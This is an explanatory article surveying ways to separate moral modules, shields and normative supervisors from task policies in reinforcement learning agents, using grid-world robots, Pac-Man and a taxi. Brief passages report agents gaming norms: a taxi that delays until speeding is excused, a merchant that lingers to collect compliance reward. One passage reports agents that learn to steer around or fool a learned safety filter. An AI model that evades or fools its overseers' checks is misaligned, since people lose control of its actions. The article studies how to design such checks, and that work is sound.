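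Waiting at the bridge, by contrast, would usually be worthwhile even if the robot had no idea how long people could stay afloat. In Dargasz's random version of the bridge world, anyone in the water has a one in ten chance of drowning at each step, and a collision knocks somebody in only half the time. Waiting one step multiplies the expected value of the rescue by 0.9 for the discount and by another 0.9 for the person's chance of survival. The rescue is worth at most 1, so waiting reduces its value by at most 0.19. A collision loses 0.5 on average, before counting the time needed to fetch the person who fell in. Even if the chance of drowning is three in ten, waiting loses at most 0.37.

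This is only arithmetic, because Dargasz did not train a single-policy agent in the random version. The thesis's weight calculation needs every action to have one definite outcome, and Dargasz suggests trying a different method for that version in future. Still, the arithmetic makes it unlikely that the robot waits only because it has learned the 15-step limit on this map. It waits because the designer set the penalty for a push equal to the reward for a rescue.

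Dargasz has a better objection to that arrangement. A robot that maximises reward will switch from waiting to rushing at some chance of drowning, and nobody chooses that threshold on moral grounds. It depends on the discount factor, the sizes of the rewards and the layout of the map. In principle, a robot could change its behaviour when the chance of drowning rises from 0.10 to 0.11, a difference that probably has no moral significance. A designer who ranks one rule above another at least makes the choice openly. Using numerical rewards also commits the designer to judging actions by their outcomes, and philosophers dispute whether every moral theory can take that form.

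None of this shows that the reason-based agent was right to push people. Another explanation for the 44 pushes is that its moral module excluded a harmless way to rescue someone. The module counts only the rescue network's chosen move as rescuing, which rules out even a short wait.

Dargasz's observations suggest that this assumption leads to needless pushing. After pushing somebody in, the robot pulls that person out first, because they are nearest, and then goes on to the person it originally set out to save. On this map a collision always puts the victim in the water, and pulling them out takes at least one move. In states where the bridge would have cleared within one step, then, pushing probably saved no time over waiting. With no penalty for pushing, the rescue network was not trained to prefer waiting, and the module never checked whether another move was equally good.

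Dargasz comes close to this explanation when discussing future work, and suggests letting any move count as rescuing if its expected return is high enough. The robot could then wait at the bridge and fulfill both duties, and the module would detect no conflict. Somebody would have to decide what "high enough" means, which brings back a version of the threshold problem, but the people responsible for the robot could now set the threshold deliberately.

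So overfitting explains the robot that waits by the river, but it doesn't explain the robot that waits at the bridge well. At the bridge, the single policy had an advantage. It learned from penalties for pushing and bonuses for rescuing at the same time, so it could find a move that served both duties. The reason-based agent turned each duty into a set of moves separately, and had lost that move by the time it compared the sets. A designer could correct how this particular module turns duties into moves without giving up the module.

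### A larger map

Dargasz also tried to repeat the comparison on a nine-by-nine map with three bridges, four people walking around and a drowning time of 20 steps. The reason-based agent did fairly well. Its task and rescue networks trained for 5,000 episodes each, and its bridge-guarding network trained for 100,000 one-step episodes. The judge then corrected the agent for 100 episodes. In 1,000 test episodes, the agent made every delivery, detected 40 conflicts and pushed people 40 times. Somebody was in the water in 577 episodes, and the agent collected 568 rescue rewards, so it failed to complete the rescue in at least nine of those episodes.

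There was no single-policy agent to compare the reason-based agent with, because calculating the ethical weight took longer than the two-hour limit Dargasz had set. The algorithm has to work through the possible states, and a state includes the position of everyone on the map, so each additional walker multiplies the number of states by roughly the number of squares on that person's path. The reason-based agent's networks avoid this problem because they learn from a sample of situations and don't need a complete list.

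Two hours is not very long, and faster code or a bigger computer might well have finished the calculation on this map, but a few more pedestrians would soon cancel the gain. A designer could also skip the calculation and train a single policy with a generous weight, such as 20. The robot might behave well, but the designer would have no proof that 20 was enough and would have to test the whole policy to find states where it wasn't. Jahn and colleagues predicted this difficulty.

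## In what other ways has the work been divided?

The reason-based agent's moral module works alongside the task policy, limiting its next move or taking over from it. Other researchers have split learning agents differently. A moral module can filter a trained policy's moves, share control with a second complete policy, or penalise an agent only during training. Several of the experiments use the arcade game Pac-Man, in which a rule against eating ghosts conflicts with maximising the score.

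### A supervisor for a trained policy

Pac-Man moves through a maze eating food pellets while two ghosts wander at random. Each of the 97 pellets is worth 10 points, clearing the maze adds another 500, and every step subtracts a point. If a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game ends and the player loses 500 points. The maze also has two power pellets. For a while after Pac-Man eats one, the ghosts are "scared", and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. The most a player can score is about 2,170 points, or 1,370 without eating ghosts.

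Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021), in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, add a rule to Pac-Man that forbids eating ghosts, and call this version "vegan" Pac-Man. They first train an ordinary task policy on the game's score, then add a normative supervisor. At every step the supervisor receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and the available moves. It removes any move that would break a rule, and the policy chooses the remaining move with the highest Q-value.

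The supervisor uses a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from facts and rules. Neufeld and colleagues write the rules in defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means the logic deals with what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted. "Defeasible" means further information can overturn a conclusion, as with the default rules in Dargasz's robot. A designer can rank conflicting rules and express a permission as a rule that only blocks a prohibition.

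A ban on eating ghosts is no use to a program that knows only coordinates and moves, so the supervisor also needs rules about what counts as eating one. Suppose Pac-Man is on square (2, 3) and a scared ghost is two squares to the north, on (2, 5). The supervisor reasons as follows:

1. A ghost is in range to the north if it is at most one step from the square north of Pac-Man. That square is (2, 4), so this ghost is in range.
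2. If a scared ghost is in range to the north, going north counts as eating it.
3. The rules forbid eating ghosts, so they also forbid going north.

The ghost may well move in another direction, but the supervisor removes any move that could end with Pac-Man eating it. Pac-Man can still stop, because the ghost can't reach (2, 3) in one step.

Sometimes every move is forbidden, as when Pac-Man is in a corridor with a scared ghost close by on each side and could eat one whether it goes left, goes right or stands still. The supervisor then looks for the least bad move. For each move, it assumes that the move is obligatory and runs the theorem prover again. The move's score is the number of rules that apply minus the number that the assumption defeats. The supervisor passes the highest-scoring moves to the policy, which chooses among them by game points.

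Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, credit the idea to an Indian school of philosophy. Kumārila, a seventh-century author from that school, discussed how to handle conflicting commands in the Vedas, and the principle was to prefer a norm that conflicts with as few others as possible. The scoring is easy to adjust by adding rules. When the researchers added a rule that Pac-Man must stay put whenever it eats a ghost, the supervisor's only recommendation in one such trap became "stop", since moving would now break two rules. But the score only counts broken rules, so breaking one grave rule could score better than breaking two trivial ones.

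In the 2022 tests, a policy that had learned to hunt scared ghosts won 90.9% of 1,000 games without the supervisor and ate about 1.74 ghosts per game. With the supervisor, it won 90.7% and ate 0.043 ghosts per game. Its average score fell from 1,608 to 1,210, and eating fewer ghosts accounts for about 340 of those 398 points. The theorem prover took about 1 millisecond per decision, or 46 milliseconds when it had to find the lesser evil.

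The supervisor also saves a record whenever no move complies, which helps people improve the rules. In 2021 the researchers tested a "vegetarian" version in which the blue ghost was the only one Pac-Man must not eat, and Pac-Man ate one blue ghost in 100 games. The records showed four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply. Without retraining the policy, the researchers added a rule to keep Pac-Man away from those places when a ghost was near, and it ate no blue ghosts in the next 100 games. But a drop from one ghost to none is very little evidence that the rule helped, and in the 1,000-game tests a better-trained policy ate no blue ghosts even without it.

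Another new rule, a ban on power pellets, hurt Pac-Man's results much more. Pac-Man can win without power pellets, and if it never eats one, the ghosts never become scared and it can't break the vegan rule. Under the ban, Pac-Man ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of its games. The forbidden squares created new dead ends where ghosts could trap it. The policy also didn't take the ban into account and kept selecting moves through those squares. When the supervisor removed such a move, the policy's next choice was sometimes to stop, and Pac-Man then stood still until the situation changed or a ghost caught it.

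Even so, this design comes close to full separation. People can change the rules without touching the policy, the policy learns without the supervisor, and only a list of moves passes between them. The agent's behavior is also easier to explain, because the supervisor can log the rule behind every blocked move, and switching the supervisor off reliably shows what the policy would have done alone.

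Separate training depends on freezing the policy once the supervisor is in place. In one variant, Pac-Man was allowed to eat any number of ghosts after its first violation. It broke the rule in 55 of 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues explain that the policy was still learning from the score, so the points for permitted ghosts led Pac-Man into more situations where it couldn't avoid eating one.

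### Two policies and a chooser

A supervisor needs explicit rules, but people sometimes find it easier to demonstrate good behaviour than to write it down. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) therefore train two complete policies for Pac-Man and use an orchestrator to choose which policy acts at each step.

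The reward policy learns from the game's score, and averaged 1,676 points over 100 games. The constraint policy starts from 100 demonstrations of play that avoids eating ghosts. A method called inverse reinforcement learning infers from them rewards that would make such play worthwhile, and the constraint policy trains on those rewards. The demonstrator was a program trained with a penalty of 1,000 for every ghost it ate, and it made a random move 3% of the time to imitate human error. The inferred rewards made eating a ghost about four times as bad as losing the game. On its own, the constraint policy averaged 1,269 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game.

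Although that is already good behaviour, Noothigattu and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*, give two reasons why the agent also needs the reward policy. People who are good at showing what to avoid may be poor at scoring points. Demonstrations may also be impractical to collect in dangerous parts of an environment, where the agent has to learn for itself.

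The orchestrator is a contextual bandit, like Dargasz's bridge-guarding network, except that it chooses between policies rather than moves. The only feature of the game it sees is the distance to the nearest scared ghost. It keeps an estimate of how well each policy does at a given distance, along with a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. To choose, it draws a plausible value for each policy at random and gives control to the one with the higher value. A policy with a poor but uncertain estimate therefore still gets a turn now and then. After each move, the orchestrator receives the reward

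λ*C* + (1 − λ)*G*

where *G* is the points from the move plus the discounted value of the new state under the reward policy. *C* is the equivalent sum for the constraint policy, using the rewards inferred from the demonstrations.

The designer sets the balance between the two policies with λ (lambda). At 0 the orchestrator always uses the reward policy, and at 1 it always uses the constraint policy. Pac-Man ate many ghosts at every setting up to 0.215 and almost none above 0.22, rather than eating gradually fewer as λ rose.

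Rough arithmetic suggests why the change is so abrupt. After rescaling, the inferred penalty for eating a ghost is about 930, while the game pays 200. Eating stops being worthwhile when 930λ exceeds 200(1 − λ), which is when λ is above about 0.18. The trade-off is the same for nearly every ghost, so Pac-Man's behaviour towards all of them changes at about the same value of λ. The measured threshold is slightly higher, perhaps because *C* and *G* also include the value of what happens later.

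At moderate settings above the threshold, the orchestrator learned to use the reward policy until Pac-Man ate a power pellet, switch to the constraint policy while any ghost was scared, and then switch back. When no ghost is scared, Pac-Man can't break the rule, so it can safely chase points.

This agent only partly separates the task from moral decisions. The inferred rewards cover food pellets, winning and losing as well as ghosts, so the constraint policy can play the whole game by itself. While it is in control, it decides where to look for food as well as which ghosts to avoid. The two policies train separately, but the orchestrator has to learn with both of them. The norms aren't written down, so changing one means collecting new demonstrations. Noothigattu and colleagues chose this design over merging the rewards because it lets an observer see which policy made each move. But an observer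 who knows that the constraint policy moved Pac-Man left still doesn't know what was wrong with moving right.

### Norms as penalties

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses the normative supervisor during training instead. The agent can make any move, but it receives a fixed penalty whenever the theorem prover can derive that the move is forbidden. The agent learns two sets of Q-values, one predicting points and the other predicting penalties.

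The agent can combine the points and penalties with a weighted sum, as in ethical embedding, or with a lexicographic choice. In a lexicographic choice, the agent finds the moves with the best penalty value and uses the points only to choose among those, so no number of points can make up for an extra expected violation.

This removes one of the numbers a designer would otherwise have to tune. If every penalty doubles, every policy's total penalty doubles as well, and the policies stay in the same order. Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty therefore has no effect on which policies count as ethical. (A weighted sum still needs a large enough weight.)

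Neufeld tried the method on a small version of Pac-Man with one ghost and one power pellet. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and was tested over 1,000. The rule was more abstract this time. Pac-Man had a duty to be benevolent, eating a person counted as not being benevolent, and eating the blue ghost counted as eating a person. The weighted sum and the lexicographic choice gave identical results, so they share a row here.

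| Training | Supervisor filters moves in the test | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Points and penalties | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Points only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Points and penalties | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Penalties reduced ghost-eating to a sixth of its original level, but the agent still ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games. The filter alone eliminated ghost-eating but ruined the agent's play. With both, the agent won the most games, had the highest average score, and ate only one ghost in 1,000 games. It ate that ghost by accident, when Pac-Man and the ghost reached the power pellet together and the ghost became scared just as they collided.

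Some norms can't be checked from a single move, such as a rule that a merchant must reach the market before sunset. Restraining bolts, named after the devices that keep droids obedient in *Star Wars*, give each norm an automaton that tracks progress using a few possible states, such as "on the way", "arrived" and "too late". The agent observes the automaton's state along with its surroundings, so it can learn how its earlier steps affect whether it is complying.

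The original restraining bolt, designed for safety, gave agents a reward for complying. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) shows how this can go wrong, using the example of a merchant agent that collects wood and ore to sell. The norm forbids cutting wood from trees. When there is no tree nearby, the merchant complies by doing nothing, and still receives the reward at every step. It can therefore gain reward by lingering in a bandit-infested area instead of going to market.

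In their example, a merchant that starts in that area has three options: obey the norm and sell only ore, ignore the norm and sell both goods, or stay put for 15 steps and collect rewards for compliance. With a discount factor of 0.9, obeying beats ignoring the norm only if the reward is above 103.1, and beats staying put only if the reward is below 60.0. No reward meets both conditions, so the merchant will either cut the tree or fail to do its job.

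Neufeld and colleagues' normative restraining bolts penalise violations instead, so the merchant gains nothing by waiting. One set of norms requires it to avoid dangerous areas and, if bandits attack it in one, to hand over its goods instead of fighting. When the merchant had to pass through a dangerous area, it handed over its goods, and when it later had a choice, it took the safe route. Under a norm requiring it to reach the market by sunset, it took a shorter and less profitable road.

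The researchers found suitable penalties by trial and error. The penalty is 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over the goods there. The second duty is only a fallback for when the merchant has already broken the first, but someone reading the penalties would think it mattered 24 times as much. The larger penalty presumably has to outweigh the value of the goods, so a change in prices could require retuning.

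Ranking the norms avoids this. Neufeld and colleagues suggested ranking as a next step, along with using ethical embedding methods to calculate the smallest sufficient penalties. Ordered normative restraining bolts, which followed in 2025, treat each norm as a separate objective and derive the penalties from the designer's ranking.

A simplified example without discounting shows how penalties can be calculated from a ranking of norms. Suppose the merchant can never gain more than 40 points by breaking a norm. A penalty of 41 is then enough for the lower-ranked norm. Breaking the higher-ranked norm might gain the merchant 40 points and also let it avoid two violations of the lower one, saving another 82 points in penalties, so the higher norm needs a penalty above 122. If market prices double, the penalties are recalculated, but the designer's only moral judgement, which norm comes first,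 stays the same.

A ranking therefore provides much of the separation in specification that hand-tuned penalties lack, but the other kinds of separation are mostly lost. The agent learns its task and its norms together, and with restraining bolts a single policy then chooses every move. Neufeld's lexicographic agent keeps separate Q-values for penalties. These at least show whether it expected a move to lead to a violation, but they combine the penalties for all the norms into one total.

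### A debate between stakeholders

Under any of these designs, someone still has to decide what the norms are, and the people affected by an agent may disagree about them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) presents π-NoCCHIO, a design in which these people argue over the norms through software.

It builds on two earlier systems. One is Jiminy, a moral adviser that represents each stakeholder by an avatar, a program that contains that party's norms and arguments. For a smart home, the stakeholders might be the family, the manufacturer and the legal system. Jiminy first tries to resolve a dilemma by comparing their arguments, then by pooling their norms, and only as a last resort by deciding whose view takes precedence. It recommends actions in advance and doesn't learn from their results.

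AJAR, which Alcaraz helped to develop, evaluates an agent's behaviour during training, after the agent has acted. Each judge in AJAR is a program responsible for one moral value. For instance, a judge that accepts three arguments in the agent's favour and one against can award it three quarters of a point. AJAR then combines the judges' awards with the task reward, so success at the task can make up for a poor moral score. Alcaraz considers this acceptable for weighing moral values but wrong for norms that an agent has a duty to obey.

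π-NoCCHIO combines Jiminy's stakeholders with AJAR's practice of judging afterwards, and adds Neufeld's separate Q-values for violations. In Alcaraz's main example, a self-driving taxi has stopped on a city road beside a nearly empty car park, and the norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar argues for an exception because the vehicle is a taxi. The law enforcement avatar replies that there is parking nearby. To settle the debate, the program accepts every argument that nothing attacks, discards the arguments that those attack, and repeats the process with what remains. Nothing attacks the point about parking, so the exception fails, the norm stands and the taxi receives a violation signal of −1. If there had been no parking nearby, the exception would have succeeded and the same stop would have cost nothing.

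The avatars are needed only during training. Alcaraz recommends removing them from the finished taxi so that nobody can extract a company's private arguments from it. After an accident, investigators could reconnect them to find out which norms applied.

The trained taxi chooses lexicographically, putting violations ahead of reward. Alcaraz worries that this may be too strict and proposes a version with a tolerance, δ (delta). The taxi keeps every action whose violation value is within δ of the best one, then picks the action with the highest reward. Alcaraz illustrates the rule with three actions:

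| Action | Violation value | Reward value | Kept if δ = 0 | Kept if δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| *b* | −1 | 20 | No | No |
| *c* | −0.2 | 15 | No | Yes |

With no tolerance, the taxi has to choose *a*. With a tolerance of 0.3, it can choose between *a* and *c*, and it takes *c* because its reward is higher. With a tolerance of 1, it would choose *b* and accept one expected violation.

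A small tolerance is useful even for a designer who wants strict compliance. Learned values are never exact, so without a tolerance the taxi might reject a much better action over a meaningless difference between 0.999 and 0.998. But the tolerance applies to each decision separately, so it doesn't limit the total for a trip. A taxi that used up a tolerance of 0.3 ten times could add three expected violations. Choosing the tolerance δ also means deciding how much risk of a violation is acceptable, and a strict ranking was supposed to avoid that kind of threshold.

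Alcaraz tested the design on a ten-by-ten grid, where the taxi had to collect a passenger and deliver them to a building. It had to keep off the pavement, obey the speed limit and not stop on the road, though the last two rules had exceptions. One passenger was waiting on the road, and another was waiting at a parking spot for a slightly smaller reward. After two million training steps, which took about ten minutes, the taxi earned a reward of 77 out of a possible 79 without a violation. It fell short because it couldn't tell exactly when morning would end and its taxi service would begin.

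In a second version, where waiting without a passenger carried no penalty, the taxi earned the maximum of 140.5, partly by waiting until evening, when running late with a passenger would excuse its speeding. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. On another map, the taxi could take a short cut across a single square of pavement. The strict taxi stayed on the road, while one with a tolerance of 1 took the short cut and earned a higher reward.

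These tests compare only the strict and tolerant versions of π-NoCCHIO. They show that the design can work on a small map, but not whether it does better than a supervisor or a set of restraining bolts. A supervisor checks one move at a time, so it may approve a move that makes a violation unavoidable later. π-NoCCHIO has an advantage here in principle, because its violation value also covers violations that are likely to follow a move.

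π-NoCCHIO separates specification well, because stakeholders can write their arguments without knowing how the taxi learns. Training thoroughly mixes task and moral learning, since the taxi learns about rewards and violations from the same trips. After training, the taxi keeps its values for rewards and violations separate, but no independent module checks its actions. However, Alcaraz lets a human operator override a norm's exceptions by adding the norm's status to what the taxi observes. The taxi learned to obey the speed limit in a test where the limit sometimes applied regardless of any excuse. The operator can override exceptions only for norms included in training.

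The table compares how far each design separates the task from the norms.

| Design | What passes between the parts | Specification | Training | Running | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normative supervisor | Permitted moves, at every step after training | Separate | Separate if the policy stops learning | Separate | Good: the rule behind each blocked move is on record |
| Policy orchestration | Control of the agent, at every step | Mixed: demonstrations contain both task and norms | Partly separate: the two policies learn apart, the orchestrator with both | Mixed: each policy plays the whole game | Partial: shows which policy moved, but not why |
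| Penalties and restraining bolts | Penalties, during training | Separate if norms are ranked, partly separate if penalties are tuned | Mixed | Mostly mixed | Weak: at best, a total for expected penalties |
| π-NoCCHIO | Violation signals, during training | Separate | Mixed | Partly separate: two sets of values, but no live check | Partial: investigators can rerun the debate about the norms |

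## Can the task policy be trained without the moral module?

The normative supervisor in Pac-Man is almost fully separate from the task policy, partly because the policy learns the game before anyone attaches the supervisor. If training the policy first always worked, a company could train a delivery robot once and sell it to many cities, and each city would only have to add a moral module with its own rules. When Dargasz tried a small version of this in the bridge world, the robot never delivered a package.

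The map has two bridges, and a person stands still on the left one. Dargasz first trained a task policy without the shield. The delivery reward doesn't penalise pushing people, so a robot starting in the top left corner learned to take the shortest route, over the left bridge. Dargasz then switched the shield on and tested the robot from that corner in 1,000 episodes of up to 100 steps. The robot kept trying to step onto the left bridge and the shield stopped it every time, so it pushed nobody but made no deliveries. (Dargasz once writes "right bridge" here, but the set-up and the figure show the left one.)

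Dargasz also tried shielded training, in which the shield is already on while the task policy learns. The robot trained this way learned to use the right bridge and made all 1,000 deliveries, again without pushing anyone.

The 1,000 episodes were probably repeats of much the same run, because the person never moved and every episode began on the same square. They therefore provide less evidence than 1,000 varied episodes would. Still, one clear failure is enough to show that a developer can't always add the shield after training. Dargasz concludes that full decoupling is impossible for moral constraints, because the robot has to respect them while it does its job.

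Pac-Man sometimes got stuck in the same way under the ban on power pellets. Neufeld and colleagues call this a shortcoming of their decoupled approach and suggest learning the task and the norms together. They also tested a stricter ban that closed off regions of the maze around the power pellets. Pac-Man lost every game under this ban, but no training could have prevented that because some of the food it needed was inside those regions.

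A norm can therefore reduce performance in two ways. The norm itself can lower the best performance a compliant policy can reach, and separate training can leave the agent below that level because its policy learned without the norm. Under the stricter Pac-Man ban, the norm alone made winning impossible. At the blocked bridge, the norm required only a detour, but the robot made no deliveries because it was trained separately. Both losses occurred under the milder ban, and nobody measured how much each contributed.

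Neufeld's later experiment on a small maze gives a rough idea of how much separate training reduces performance. Under the supervisor's filter, the agent trained on penalties as well as points had a win rate about 40 percentage points higher than the agent trained on points alone. The same filter restricted both agents, so the restriction itself doesn't explain the difference. However, the agent trained on penalties also won more games without the filter, so the penalties seem to have made it a better player in general, and only part of the difference can come from learning to work within the norms.

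### How a shield changes the values

Let *A* be the set of all the robot's moves, and let *C*(*s*) be the moves that the shield permits in state *s*. Without a shield, the best possible action values satisfy the Bellman equation

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*), where *a′* can be any move in *A*.

The sum runs over the possible next states, *s′*. With a shield, the equation becomes

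*Q*ᶜ(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) max *Q*ᶜ(*s′*, *a′*), where *a′* must be a move in *C*(*s′*).

The only difference is the set of moves over which the maximum is taken. But the value of each move depends on the values of the moves that come after it, so removing a move in one state can lower values all the way back to the start. The robot with a shield therefore faces a different decision problem from the one its task policy solved. Switching the shield on removes moves but doesn't update the old values, which still depend on moves the robot can no longer make.

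Suppose a robot is at a fork, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 on arrival. The left route takes 4 steps and is worth 0.9³, or 0.729, while the right route takes 8 steps and is worth 0.9⁷, or 0.478. The shield blocks the left route after the first step.

| Place | Move | Value without shield | Value with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | Left | 0.729 | 0.387 |
| Fork | Right | 0.478 | 0.478 |
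| One step along the left route | Forward | 0.810 | Blocked |
| One step along the left route | Wait | 0.729 | 0.387 |
| One step along the left route | Go back | 0.656 | 0.430 |

A robot with the old values goes left. When the shield blocks "forward", the best remaining move is "wait", because its value of 0.729 is calculated on the assumption that the robot will go forward on the next step. Nothing has changed by the next step, so the robot keeps waiting forever. Removing the option to wait wouldn't help, because the robot would go back to the fork, where left still has a higher value than right, and walk up to the obstacle again.

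With the correct values for the shielded problem, the robot would go right at the fork. If it started one step along the left route, it would turn back.

The same thing happens on any grid where the robot can move in four directions or stand still, as long as its old values are accurate and the only reward is for reaching the goal. Suppose the goal is *n* steps away. Every move to a neighbouring square changes that distance by one, so a move that doesn't bring the robot closer leaves it *n* + 1 steps away, while standing still leaves it *n* steps away. If the shield blocks every move that leads closer to the goal, a task policy trained without the shield will therefore stand still rather than take a detour, however short.

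Standing still is often the right thing to do. In Dargasz's main test, on the map with one bridge, the person walked on after a moment and the robot delivered every package. Dargasz trained the bridge-guarding network last, so the robot's task policy must have been trained without the shield. Waiting worked in that test, but it ruined the robot's deliveries when the person stayed put.

A safety guarantee doesn't prevent an agent from getting stuck. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires, roughly, that an agent that has complied so far always has a way to keep complying, and a robot that stands beside a bridge forever meets that requirement.

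Shields usually intervene late, which makes the problem worse. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that most shields that check an agent's chosen moves intervene only when the agent is about to do something unsafe, and that they can force it into safe but inferior behaviour. The delivery robot gets no warning at the fork, where it could avoid the obstacle most easily.

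### When separate training does no harm

Training the task policy separately does not hurt task performance if, in every state the robot can reach with the shield on, the shield permits at least one move that was optimal without it. Under this condition, the permitted move with the highest value calculated without the shield is optimal. By picking that move each time, the robot does as well as it would with no shield, and no shielded policy can do better.

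One of Neufeld and colleagues' tests comes close to this case. Besides the policy that hunted scared ghosts, they trained one that couldn't tell scared ghosts from ordinary ones and so learned to avoid them all. This policy's choices rarely conflicted with the rule against eating ghosts. It won 90.5% of its games without the supervisor and 91.4% with it, and its average score barely changed.

The condition is stricter than necessary if the developer accepts the loss in task performance that comes from following the norm. Separate training causes no further loss as long as the permitted move with the highest old value is also the best move under the shielded values. This is why the robot on the map with one bridge did well. It loses a step or two waiting for the person to cross, but a robot with the shielded values would have waited too.

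More permissive shields make both conditions easier to meet. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026), several agents, each with a limited view, try to reach their targets without colliding. With a permissive shield, agents given the shield only after training did as well as agents trained with it, and neither group had any collisions. With an over-cautious shield, both groups did only slightly better than agents moving at random, because the shield allowed so few actions that training with it could not make up for the restriction.

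A developer who has both the task policy and the moral module can check the condition by running the policy and recording every state in which the shield removes all of the policy's best moves. This check requires the moral module, so a company that trains its robot first and lets each city attach a module later can't know during training which cities will have a blocked bridge.

### Training with the shield on

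Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that shielded training need not reduce performance any more than the safety constraint itself does. They treat the safety filter as part of the environment. The learner proposes an action, the filter replaces it with a safe one if it is unsafe, and the learner sees only what happens next. An agent that finds the best policy in this filtered environment, and then runs with the same filter, gets as much reward as the best policy that never breaks the constraint.

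The argument relies on a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action and leaves every safe one alone. The learner can then behave in any safe way, but no unsafe way, in the filtered world, so the best policy there is also the best safe policy. The filter must also stay the same over time, and training must start from safe states.

Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car on two tasks. In one, it had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls. In the other, it had to drive fast around a circle without leaving a walled area. With a filter that simulated the consequences of each action, the car committed no violations during training and ended up performing as well as or better than cars trained without a filter. It also learned faster in the circle task, probably because it wasted less time on dangerous driving. The researchers didn't test a car that trained without the filter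 and got it afterwards, so their results don't show how much separate training would have hurt performance.

Oh and colleagues describe the separation between safety and performance as complete, whereas Dargasz says that full decoupling is impossible. The two claims are compatible because the moral module can be independent of the task policy even when the task policy depends on the moral module. In Oh and colleagues' method, the task policy needs no information about the filter, and engineers can compute one filter and reuse it for any number of tasks, but the filter has to be running while each task policy trains.

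Ready-made tools now support this kind of training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that gives the agent a list of permitted actions at every training step. In one test, agents had to cross a grid without slipping into lava. Agents shielded this way earned high rewards early on with few accidents, while an unshielded agent learned to reach the goal reasonably well but slipped into the lava throughout training.

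A policy trained with a shield has to adapt when the shield changes. In one experiment in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner's reward dropped when the shield first changed, after about 1,000 episodes, and recovered as the policy adapted. A moral shield is likely to change whenever the moral judge teaches the robot a new rule. In Dargasz's main experiment, the judge began giving corrections only after all the networks had trained, so to train them with the shield, someone would have had to put the bridge rule in force beforehand.

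Having the shield on during training may not be enough either, because the result depends on the learning rule. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) study agents whose chosen actions a supervisor sometimes overrides. They prove that if the agent records the action it actually carried out, and every action still gets tried often enough in every state, ordinary Q-learning converges to the values of the problem without a supervisor. This happens because the Q-learning update takes the maximum over all actions, including any that the supervisor would stop.

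With a permanent shield, the robot never tries the blocked move and so never corrects its estimate of that move's value. If the estimate for "forward" starts at zero in a table of values, this does no harm. If it starts at 0.81 because the robot first trained without a shield, it stays at 0.81, and further training with the shield on won't get the robot away from the bridge. A designer can fix this by taking the maximum over permitted moves only. The designer can also record the move the robot proposed, so that the robot learns that proposing "forward" brings no progress.

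Langlois and Everitt also give a reason to be wary of these remedies. An agent that learns how a supervisor affects its rewards may steer towards situations where the supervisor interferes less. They cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to fool a learned filter. Dargasz's shield is also a learned network, and it might underestimate some risks on an unfamiliar map. A task policy trained with the shield could then learn to cross the bridge when the shield underestimates the danger, since those crossings would bring faster deliveries. A policy trained without the shield might make the same crossings by chance, but it would have no incentive to learn where the shield fails.

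*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) points out that a shield may be unnecessary once the agent has learned an optimal policy, though it can also stay on as a monitor. Keeping a moral module on after training is much safer than removing it. A robot that could never make the blocked moves in training has had no chance to learn that they are bad, so its value estimates for them may be arbitrary.

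Sometimes nobody can even list the permitted moves until there is a task policy. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, consider norms with a probability in them, such as a duty to reach a certain place with a probability of at least 0.3. Whether a move is compatible with such a norm depends on what the agent will do afterwards. Their algorithm starts with any policy that satisfies the norm and then repeats these steps:

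1. Calculate the probability of satisfying the norm from each state under the current policy.
2. In each state, permit only the actions that keep this probability high enough.
3. Switch to the permitted action with the highest value, if that improves the policy.

The final policy satisfies the shielded Bellman equation, but the set of permitted moves in that equation depends on the policy itself. Makarova and Abbas therefore prove only that no change in a single state would improve the policy without breaking the norm. A better policy may need several changes at once. Suppose a delivery robot could safely take a short cut over a bridge if it slowed down there. While its policy is to rush across, the algorithm forbids the short cut. Slowing down on the bridge would only delay the delivery, so the algorithm doesn't make that change either. On a map with six states, the algorithm got stuck on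 a policy that satisfied the norm but earned less reward than the best one. Adding some random choices often got it unstuck.

### Why moral goals interfere less

A moral goal such as rescuing someone causes less trouble for separate training. Once the rescue network returns control, the task policy can use all its moves again, and the values learned earlier are correct wherever the robot is.

This works only if the task policy can resume from any state in which a rescue might leave it. Dargasz trained the task policy from random starting positions, so it could reach the delivery point from anywhere on the map. A policy trained only from the top left corner might not have found its way back from a distant stretch of shore. Some tasks are harder to resume than a delivery. A robot that leaves a pan on a hot stove to help someone may come back to a situation its training never covered.

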